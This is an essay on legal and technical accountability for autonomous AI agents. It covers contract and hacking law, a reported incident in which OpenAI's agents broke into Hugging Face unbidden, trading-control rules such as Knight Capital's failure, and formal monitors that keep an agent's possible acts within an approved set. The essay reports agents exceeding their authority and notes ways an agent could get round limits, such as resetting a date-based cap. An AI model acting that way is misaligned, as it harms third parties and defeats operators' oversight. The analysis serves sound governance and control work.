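A contract may fail if one side knew that the other was making a mistake, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts when programs do the trading. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that the side that gained must have known the price was wrong. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held that the platform had broken its contract by reversing the trades. This approach suits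 a program whose every response follows from what its author wrote. With a language-model agent, neither the developer nor the operator has decided in advance how it will respond to a given offer, so there may be no relevant knowledge to find.

### Contracts nobody read

American law settled part of this before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or respond to one without human review. If the invoice agent accepts a supplier's new terms, the company can't escape them merely by proving that no employee knew.

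Dickinson Wright writes that an order the agent places is "probably" the company's agreement, and the hedge is justified. The rule removes the objection that no human reviewed the order, but it leaves others, such as fraud and mistake. It also leaves open whether the program's act counts as the company's. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) makes this condition explicit by protecting contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither statute settles when an act against instructions is attributable.

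The official commentary to the Uniform Act assumes that electronic agents work only within preset programming, but it allows that they might one day act autonomously and leaves courts to adapt the definition if that happens. The supplier with the printer paper would have a strong case by analogy with apparent authority, but a website that tricked the agent with hidden text would have a very weak one.

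### Care without intention

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, discuss the victim's problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States, for instance, has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so if liability depends on intention, replacing a person with a program could remove it.

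Ayres and Balkin's remedy is to apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done and don't require proof of a state of mind. Much of tort and contract law already uses such standards. The people and companies who design, deploy and use a program would have to meet them, because they create the risk and can reduce it. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

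That last principle deals directly with the careless clerk and the careless program. How much it would change depends on how courts apply it. If they ask only whether the operator took reasonable care, a careful operator still escapes liability where a careful employer wouldn't. To treat operators and employers alike, a court would have to compare the program's act with what a competent clerk would have done, and hold the operator liable whenever the program fell short. That comparison is easy enough for routine payments, but harder for work no clerk could do, such as checking ten thousand invoices in an hour.

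Noam Kolt is more doubtful that existing doctrine is adequate. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to diagnose what goes wrong. The agent knows things its principal doesn't, has to use discretion where its instructions don't cover a situation, may not be loyal, and may pass work on to other agents. Employers usually respond with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may work badly for agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions and act at great speed and scale. Bonuses don't motivate a program, and a supervisor who can read fifty payments an hour can't check every payment by an agent that makes five thousand in that time.

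Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility means that people can find out which agents are acting, for whom and how. It is compatible with Ayres and Balkin's position, since a court can hardly decide whether an operator took reasonable care if nobody can reconstruct what her agent did. But Kolt gives more reason to doubt that liability after the event will be enough.

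### Hacking law and the need for intent

The missing intention matters most in criminal law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

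But no employee did it, and the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, concerns intentional access without authorisation. Justice Department prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to a charge under the statute as it stands. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Ohm's testimony also focused on how poorly hacking laws extend to agents.

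Elimu Kajunju, an attorney Johnson interviewed, thinks there is more room to hold operators liable, because only the first company to have such an incident could claim it didn't know its agents might do this. This is a good reply to a company that claims to be surprised. But knowing that one's agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular system. Consciously running that risk is closer to recklessness, which is a lower standard than intention.

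The federal statute lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but Dickinson Wright notes that federal and state hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct in civil cases too. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that the company can't avoid the consequences by claiming that an AI did it.

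Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to lower the standard for everyone. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, provisions of the hacking statute would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew or had reason to know what the agent could do. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either the operator or the developer.

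That wording seems to require that the agent be reckless. This is odd, because recklessness ordinarily means that a person consciously disregards a risk. It would also be severe, because a careful operator could face criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that then did something a court called reckless. Hawley had described the idea differently two days earlier, writing in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under this version, a court would examine the operator's own conduct, such as what access she gave the agent and which warnings she ignored. This version is much more defensible, at least where prison is a possible penalty.

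The bill hadn't become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would follow if it passed. President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. If lawsuits are to replace regulation, gaps in what people can sue for matter a great deal.

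### Telling a tool what to do

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, doesn't accept that agents go rogue. At an event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist the "anthropomorphising of these tools" and the idea that they break loose with desires of their own, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems following instructions, and that the government should use the legal tools it already has.

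The argument is convincing for acts that somebody instructed, but it is harder to apply to excess acts, as when the woman tells her agent to pay only listed suppliers and it pays somebody else. Ferguson's position covers that payment only if an instruction to reach a goal, such as "pay what we owe", also counts as an instruction to take whatever steps the agent finds on the way. That view is defensible, since she chose to leave the steps to the agent, but a court would have to be persuaded of it.

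It is also unclear who the "someone" is. The Straits Times took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, whereas *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) took him to mean human operators. Ferguson didn't need to choose in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI was both, but one company developed the invoice agent and another operates it.

The speech didn't create a rule, and to penalise a practice as unfair, the FTC must prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson relied on this requirement two years earlier, when he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson thought it wrong to penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. That view is consistent with the speech if a company answers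 for what its own agents do but not for what other people do with its product. This distinction doesn't settle whether a developer is answerable when a customer's agent misbehaves without anyone misusing it.

By early October the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. This is one commentator's reading of a speech, but the advice is sensible anyway, because an operator without such records would find it hard to show a court or regulator that she had taken care.

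### "Solely responsible"

While lawmakers debate which company should pay, some suppliers have written contracts that make their customers responsible. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated terms, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms, effective from 30 October 2026, that make Meta's business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. Any company with a branded page or an advertising account accepts these terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Companies can opt out only of the arbitration terms, so a company that objects to the rest has to stop using Meta's products.

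OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since archived, already made customers responsible for all activities under their accounts. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that lawyers read the terms of a new OpenAI service for businesses as making customers give up claims unrelated to the service. Under pressure, OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November 2026 so that customers keep their unrelated claims but still give up those arising from their own "Business Agent", roughly a chatbot for that business.

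Such terms bind only the parties to them, so an injured person who never agreed to them can still sue the supplier, the operator or both. But the terms can prevent an operator who has paid the victim from recovering some of that money from the supplier. As McDonough observed, a contract can't shift the operator's duty to answer for what the system does.

There is some reason to put the loss on the operator, because she decides what the agent can access and can often limit it easily. But she can't retrain the model, and if she bears every loss, the supplier has less reason to fix faults that only it can fix.

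### Makers in Europe, passengers in Britain

By contrast, the European Union has put strict liability on the maker. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) expressly covers software and AI systems. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

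The directive also addresses the excuse that the AI did it. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person.

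The directive mostly doesn't apply to an operator, unless she modifies the product so substantially that the law treats her as its manufacturer. Individuals can claim under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies can't claim, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a payment to the wrong account. National law still governs claims against operators, which usually depend on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

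Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 departs furthest from operator answerability, because it relieves the person who switches the system on. While a vehicle authorised under the Act is driving itself, the "user-in-charge" in the driving seat commits no offence through the way it drives. The user must take over when the vehicle signals them to, and loses this immunity if the time allowed for doing so runs out. The user also remains responsible for insurance and the vehicle's condition.

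The duties fall on an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Before the vehicle can drive itself on the road, this company must satisfy the government that it is of good repute, has enough money, and can take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it or order it to put things right, and withholding safety information can be a crime. An earlier Act, from 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victim of a crash that the vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

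This resembles the rule that nobody switches a system on until somebody has signed for it, except that here a company signs for a whole type of vehicle. It also protects the person in the seat from becoming a moral crumple zone. But the model depends on a regulator being able to test the car against a fairly stable task, and on the user having little say in how it brakes or steers. Most AI agents don't meet these conditions. The woman with the invoice agent chose its task, its payees and its login. If the law excused her as it excuses the person in the car, nobody would have a legal reason to restrict the login. The Act also isn't fully in force yet, and in 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027.

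### The €480 in a California court

Suppose the company is in California and a forged copy of a listed supplier's invoice led the agent to make the €480 payment. Section 1714.46 hardly affects the real supplier's claim for payment, because paying a stranger doesn't discharge a debt.

The statute matters more if the supplier also claims damages, perhaps because the missing payment made it default on a loan. The company "used" the agent, so under clause (b) it may not argue in its defense that the agent made the payment autonomously. The supplier must still prove negligence, and California courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the case could end before the court considers the agent's role. If the case went ahead, the open bank login would be the main evidence of carelessness, since a small payment service that refused unlisted payees would have prevented the loss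 at little cost.

Under clause (c), the company could argue that the default would have happened anyway, or that nobody could have expected a missing €480 to cause one. Both arguments might well succeed. An argument that nobody could have expected a payment to the wrong party would be less likely to succeed. The company could also point to the fault of the forger, and of the supplier if the forger had copied the invoice from the supplier's unprotected mailbox.

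The company might instead sue the firm that sold it the agent. Clause (b) would then help the company, because the seller cannot blame the agent's autonomy either. But the seller would argue that the open login was the company's own fault. It would also cite its terms. Clause (c) keeps every other affirmative defence, so a term making the customer solely responsible could defeat the claim.

The outcome could be different if she had restricted the login and the agent had got round the payment service through a flaw nobody knew about. The agent's autonomy still wouldn't be a defence, but the company could show that it had taken a precaution, and it would have a serious defence that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent did.

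## Has such a duty been turned into machine limits before?

Regulators have already dealt with machines that act too fast for the people answerable for them to approve each step. In US securities trading, a broker answers for every order sent under its name, so the law requires it to install automatic checks that can stop an order. In warfare, states agree that people remain accountable for what a weapon does, but they have been slower to agree on how tightly to limit the weapon. Trading is the closer match to an AI agent, and regulators have documented trading failures in more detail.

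### The broker's name on the order

American stock exchanges take orders only from members, who must be registered brokers or dealers, and each order carries the member's identifier. By 2010 many brokers were lending their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds, whose computers could then trade almost directly. Some of those orders never passed through the broker's systems. Under an arrangement called naked access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the market.

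The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, responded with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, starts from the position that a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whoever sends the orders. With naked access, a broker could be responsible for trades it didn't know about and couldn't stop. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

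The rule therefore requires automated checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange. An order fails if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. It also fails if its price or size is outside set bounds, if it looks like a duplicate, or if the customer isn't allowed to trade that security. Brokers must measure exposure by the orders entered. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because losses can build up too quickly. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to execute, but only with a reasonable model whose accuracy it keeps monitoring.

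The checks must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from an independent supplier, but only its own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC thought the responsibility too great to leave to a customer, who would in effect be policing itself. It made an exception for a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The broker providing access can agree in writing to let that customer run certain regulatory checks, but still answers for them. Applied to the invoice agent, the rule would forbid a spending limit that the agent could edit.

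Even so, the rule demands less than the subset requirement. Controls must be "reasonably designed", but they don't have to be guaranteed to work, and a threshold limits the size of mistakes without ruling them out. If a customer with plenty of credit orders the wrong share at a normal price, the order goes through. A broker can often accept this risk because it knows roughly how much such an order could cost.

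### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other venues. The fullest account of what happened to Knight on 1 August 2012 is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

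The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

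Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

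In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led SMARS to send millions of child orders. These produced over 4 million executions, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other people's trades suffered too, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the volume. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of Knight's loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

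Knight had approved filling the 212 orders. Every child order sent after its parent had been filled went beyond that approval, although on its own it would have looked like any other order.

Knight had checks, but several were in the wrong place. Three of its systems screened orders before they reached SMARS, when nothing was yet wrong with the 212 orders. No check compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight also limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the limit didn't apply to these orders because they were for the opening auction and arrived before the opening. Even if it had applied, it wouldn't have counted repeated orders.

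Other safeguards showed the problem but couldn't stop it. The surplus shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The company also had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

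By then the market access rule had applied to Knight for over a year. Knight also had about as strong a reason to limit its router as any operator could have, because its own money was at risk. Its compliance staff had reviewed the controls in 2011, but mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. That October a different system traded on leftover test data and lost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

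This weakens any simple argument from answerability to limits. An operator who has to answer for a machine has a reason to limit it, but she can still overlook how it will go wrong. The most useful technical lesson is that a check has to come after the last component that can change or multiply an act, because anything approved earlier may not be what goes out.

### Throttles and a stop function in Europe

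The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, specify the required controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automatic limits on price, on the value and size of each order, and on the number of messages a firm sends to a market. It also requires a throttle that counts how often an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

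A throttle of that kind would probably have stopped Knight's router much sooner if it had counted outgoing orders. The American rule could have done the same, since it also covers duplicate orders and orders placed over a short period, but it leaves more of the design to the broker.

RTS 6 also requires a stop function, called "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market at once, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Cancelling can't reverse trades that have already happened, so at Knight it would have helped only if someone had used it early. Because stopping an algorithm can also cause damage, the European Commission requires firms to be able to shut one down without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the positions it leaves behind.

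The firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The woman with the invoice agent could copy this arrangement. Her list would be the standing approval, and the midnight plumber's payment, which falls outside it, would need one deliberate decision.

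### Did failures become rarer?

Nobody seems to have published a count of trading failures before and after these rules. Such a count would be hard to produce, because orders rejected by a check leave no public record, and disasters on Knight's scale are too rare to show a trend. The American rule also applied to every broker at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

The available studies measure effects other than malfunctions. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined the final part of the American rule, which took effect in November 2011. The new checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that stood ready to buy and sell could then update their prices before faster traders exploited the old ones, and trading became cheaper for everyone else despite the delays. This benefit came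 from ending a race between traders, and the study doesn't show that fewer algorithms malfunctioned.

Gao and Mizrach (2016) provide more relevant evidence in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*. They counted sharp price falls that reversed within the day, and found an average daily frequency of 1.03 per cent for 1993 to 2013 but 0.34 per cent for 2010 to 2013. The decline is weak evidence that the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) worked, because they date it from Regulation NMS, an earlier reform of how US markets handle orders, and the low-frequency years begin before brokers had to comply with Rule 15c3-5. Many such price swings also have nothing to do with a faulty order.

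Enforcement records show that brokers often got the checks wrong. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts the fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, describes firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels and firms that relied on suppliers' tools without understanding them. Some firms let a trading venue set their financial thresholds, giving up the exclusive control that the rule was meant to secure.

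In May 2022, Citigroup's controls stopped only part of a mistaken order. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, while the other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to override a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings. The controls prevented a far worse accident, but no hard limit rejected the whole order, even though it was thousands of times too large.

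That crash led the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, according to *Mind the gaps*, a summary by the consultancy Deloitte. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), a reprint of ESMA's announcement, reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading. ESMA (2026) then issued non-binding guidance because national supervisors still differed over pre-trade controls, testing and other matters. The guidance also covers the use of AI in trading.

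The case for these checks therefore rests mainly on how they work and on individual accidents. That is reasonable support for a simple mechanism, because a working check keeps the orders it rejects from reaching the market, whether or not anyone has counted how often this happens.

### Accountability for weapons

Governments have stated the principle of answerability more plainly for weapons than for trading. In 2019 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, completed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The convention's member states endorsed the principles later that year, but they aren't legally binding and don't specify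 who in the chain must answer.

In 2023 the group went beyond principle and agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage, and the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation. The draft it has negotiated since then, known as the rolling text, includes similar limits as ways to keep weapons under human judgement and control. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up the text.

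Time limits on weapons are much older than AI. A 1907 Hague convention required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. These are strictly machine limits, since they restrict what the device can do after its user has gone. Unusually, the later rule also specifies how often the limit may fail.

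A clock can enforce a limit on duration, and a navigation system can enforce one on area unless someone jams it. Limits on targets vary more in how easily a machine can enforce them. A ship's defence system can recognise an incoming missile largely by its speed and path, but recognising that a soldier has surrendered requires understanding what people are doing. In Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering troops, the column could have been the right type of target, in the right place and at the right time, so all three limits could have been met without preventing the bombing.

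Such limits make it more reasonable to require the commander to answer for the weapon's strikes, because she can know in advance roughly where and when it might strike. The weapon could still carry out a strike she would not have approved.

### Why trading was easier to limit

On an exchange, a firm can only submit, change or cancel an order. An order mostly specifies a security, a quantity, a price and whether the firm is buying or selling, so a programmer can decide what to check in each field. Nobody can do that for a general AI agent with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code. It can write a program that does something none of its other tools does, or persuade a colleague to act for it, as Shavit et al. warned.

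Trading limits are also mostly numbers. Software can compare an order with a credit limit without knowing why anybody wants the shares. But the SEC left brokers to look for fraud and manipulation after the trade, when they can study patterns across many orders. Much of what an agent's operator cares about, such as whether a file is still needed or whether an email gives away a secret, is closer to fraud than to a credit limit. She can cap the number of emails, but a single email may do the harm. A cap on spending limits the loss much more directly.

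The third advantage is that exchanges accept orders only from members, so a broker knows that every order has to leave under a member's identifier. Even so, there may be more than one route out. If a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $1 million across five exchanges, the SEC lets it set a separate limit of $200,000 at each, but it can't then move unused credit from one to another. This can leave some credit unused, but it keeps the total within $1 million. A general agent has far more routes out, and most websites and mail servers are open to anyone, so its operator has to close any routes around her limits herself.

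The invoice agent can meet all three conditions if it acts only through the payment service. Numerical limits alone wouldn't have stopped the €480 payment, but the list of payees would have, much as a broker's system blocks unapproved people and accounts.

Suppose she also lets the agent answer suppliers' emails. The payment service still stops it from paying an unlisted supplier, but the agent could email one and promise that the company will pay. She could prevent that by taking away its email access or having somebody read each message before it is sent. Otherwise she needs a check that can detect a promise, which is much harder to build than one that compares an amount with €500.

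## What exactly must be guaranteed, and when is the guarantee possible?

To work out which limits a machine can guarantee, it helps to write the subset requirement as a statement about sets.

Let E be the set of all acts the agent can enact, given its tools, its login and any component between it and the bank. Let A be the approved set. The woman has to answer for any act in E that happens, but she approved only the acts in A. The set E∖A (read "E minus A") contains the acts that are in E but not in A, which are all the excess acts the agent could enact. The subset requirement is that E∖A be empty, or equivalently that E ⊆ A.

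With the open bank login, E is far larger than A. Adding the payment service shrinks E and leaves A as it was.

### "It never has" and "it can't"

Suppose the agent made a set R of 3,000 payments in its first year, all to listed suppliers and within the limits. We know from the log that R ⊆ A, but R is only part of E, which also included payments to strangers all year. Even if next year's invoices resemble last year's, the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that mispays one invoice in a thousand, at random, has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. Next year may also be different if the developer updates the model or a forger designs an invoice to fool it. If E ⊆ A, none of this matters, because E depends on the login and the payment service, not on how the agent usually behaves.

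*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for software that answers questions from company databases. In what Wu calls statistical abstention, the software produces an answer, estimates how far to trust it, and declines if the estimate is low. In structural abstention, the software has no way to represent a question it can't answer correctly, so it needs no estimate. Wu extends the idea to agents: a component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. For the invoice agent, this could mean an order form with a fixed menu of suppliers and no field for an account number. The agent could still pick the wrong supplier, but it couldn't address an order to anyone who isn't on the menu.

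Wu admits that the design sacrifices coverage. The form has no entry for the midnight plumber either. Wu describes two years in production but gives no performance figures, so the case for the design rests on the reasoning.

Many systems use a score where the operator needs a hard limit. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) compares the two. A hard limit allows an act only if it passes every required check. With a score, each favourable sign adds points, and the act goes ahead if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the payment service awards 40 points for a familiar invoice layout, 30 for a normal amount and 30 for a listed payee, and pays any invoice that scores at least 70. The stranger's €480 invoice has a familiar layout and a normal amount, so it scores 70 and is paid even though the payee isn't listed.

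Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee a hard limit unless it turns the score into one. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, since raising the threshold to 100 would turn the score into a hard limit. Lavi is still right to warn that an ordinary fraud score, however accurate, doesn't establish E ⊆ A.

### Two empty ways to comply

Two ways of satisfying E ⊆ A achieve nothing. The woman could approve any payment to anybody, so that A contains everything the agent could do, but then the agent could pay the stranger with her approval. Or she could cancel the login, so that E is empty and therefore a subset of any A, but then the agent couldn't pay anybody.

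Milder versions of both are more likely in practice. An operator who is tired of approving exceptions might write "any payment the agent considers due", which lets the agent decide what is in A. Her paperwork would then show no excess acts, but if the directors asked why she had approved a payment to a stranger, she would have no reason to give. The mathematics can't rule this out, because it takes A as given. A is meaningful only if she decided what it contains herself and can defend it.

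Schneider (2000) points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor which enforces a stricter policy also enforces every looser policy that the stricter one implies. This makes over-restriction tempting, because an engineer who is unsure whether a limit is tight enough can always tighten it without breaking the guarantee, even to the point where the policy permits nothing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) sets out two requirements that together exclude this. A monitor is sound if it prevents every run that breaks the policy, which here means E ⊆ A. It is transparent if it never stops a run that complies, which here means E still contains every approved act the agent could have performed without the monitor. Withholding the agent's login is sound but not at all transparent. The woman doesn't need full transparency, since she could accept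 a payment service that occasionally rejects a good invoice, but E has to stay large enough for the agent to be worth running.

### Single payments and whole days

On the simplest reading, A is a set of single acts, and the enforcement point can check each one without knowing what came before. The supplier list and the €500 limit work this way. The daily limit doesn't, because whether a payment breaks it depends on what the agent has already paid that day.

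For limits of this sort, the members of E and A have to be sequences of events, and E ⊆ A means that she has approved every sequence the system can produce. She must then also approve every beginning of each sequence, because an agent that has paid three suppliers has, at some earlier moment, paid only the first two. A set that contains every beginning, or prefix, of each of its members is prefix-closed. She therefore can't sensibly approve an overpayment on condition that the supplier refunds it later, because the day's payments are over the limit until the refund arrives, and the refund may never arrive.

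A sequence check needs memory, though often only a little. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, one for before the first file read and one for after, and blocks every message in the second. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. Its monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. Ray sensibly has a trusted clock supply the date, since an agent that could set the date could get around the cap by moving it forward a day.

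Sequences of payments that satisfy all her rules may still do harm together, but then the fault lies in what she approved.

### Approved at the time

Her list and her limits will change, so the approved set needs a date. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, give a formal account of permission for systems in which agents from several organisations act on shared data, such as hospitals that pool records of a rare disease. They count an action as enacted once an agent has actually taken it. Each action carries messages that are meant to justify it, and it is permitted if it passes three tests:

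- **Valid.** The policy contained in the attached messages must be acceptable as a whole. In the policy language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use, this means that its rules don't produce an error.
- **Sourced.** The author of each attached message must really have stated it.
- **Based.** The messages must include an agreement that is in force among the parties, and the action must name it as its basis.

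Suppose the woman and the directors have agreed on the rule that paying anyone she hasn't listed is an error. To justify paying a listed supplier, the agent attaches the agreement and her statement that the supplier is on the list. It can't justify paying a stranger, whatever it attaches. If it attaches only the agreement, the rule produces an error and the payment isn't valid. If it invents a listing in her name, the payment isn't sourced, because she never made that statement. If it leaves out the agreement, the payment has no basis.

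In JustAct, statements and enacted actions stay on the record permanently, but the parties can replace their agreements. An action only needs to have been permitted when the agent enacted it, so if the woman and the directors adopt a stricter rule on Friday, Thursday's payment doesn't become an excess act. Esterhuyse and colleagues also prove that as long as the agreement behind a permitted action stands, the action remains permitted, even if someone adds new statements. An agent can therefore rely on a justification that an auditor will examine months later.

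The subset requirement should therefore say that every act the system can enact at a given time is in the set approved at that time. Later approval doesn't count, so even if the directors ratify the plumber's job the next morning, it was still an excess act at midnight. That seems right for a design requirement, because the payment service can't base its decision at midnight on an approval the directors haven't yet given.

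A payment may also be under way when a rule changes. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a system that puts new rules into effect in a single step and treats every overlapping tool call as happening either before or after that step, so that no call falls under a mix of old and new rules.

JustAct requires that an auditor be able to decide whether any enacted action was permitted, and that every auditor reach the same verdict. Esterhuyse and colleagues reject the programming language Prolog in its usual form as a policy language because some of its queries never finish. A rule such as "pay only reasonable invoices" fails the second requirement, because two careful auditors could disagree about the same invoice.

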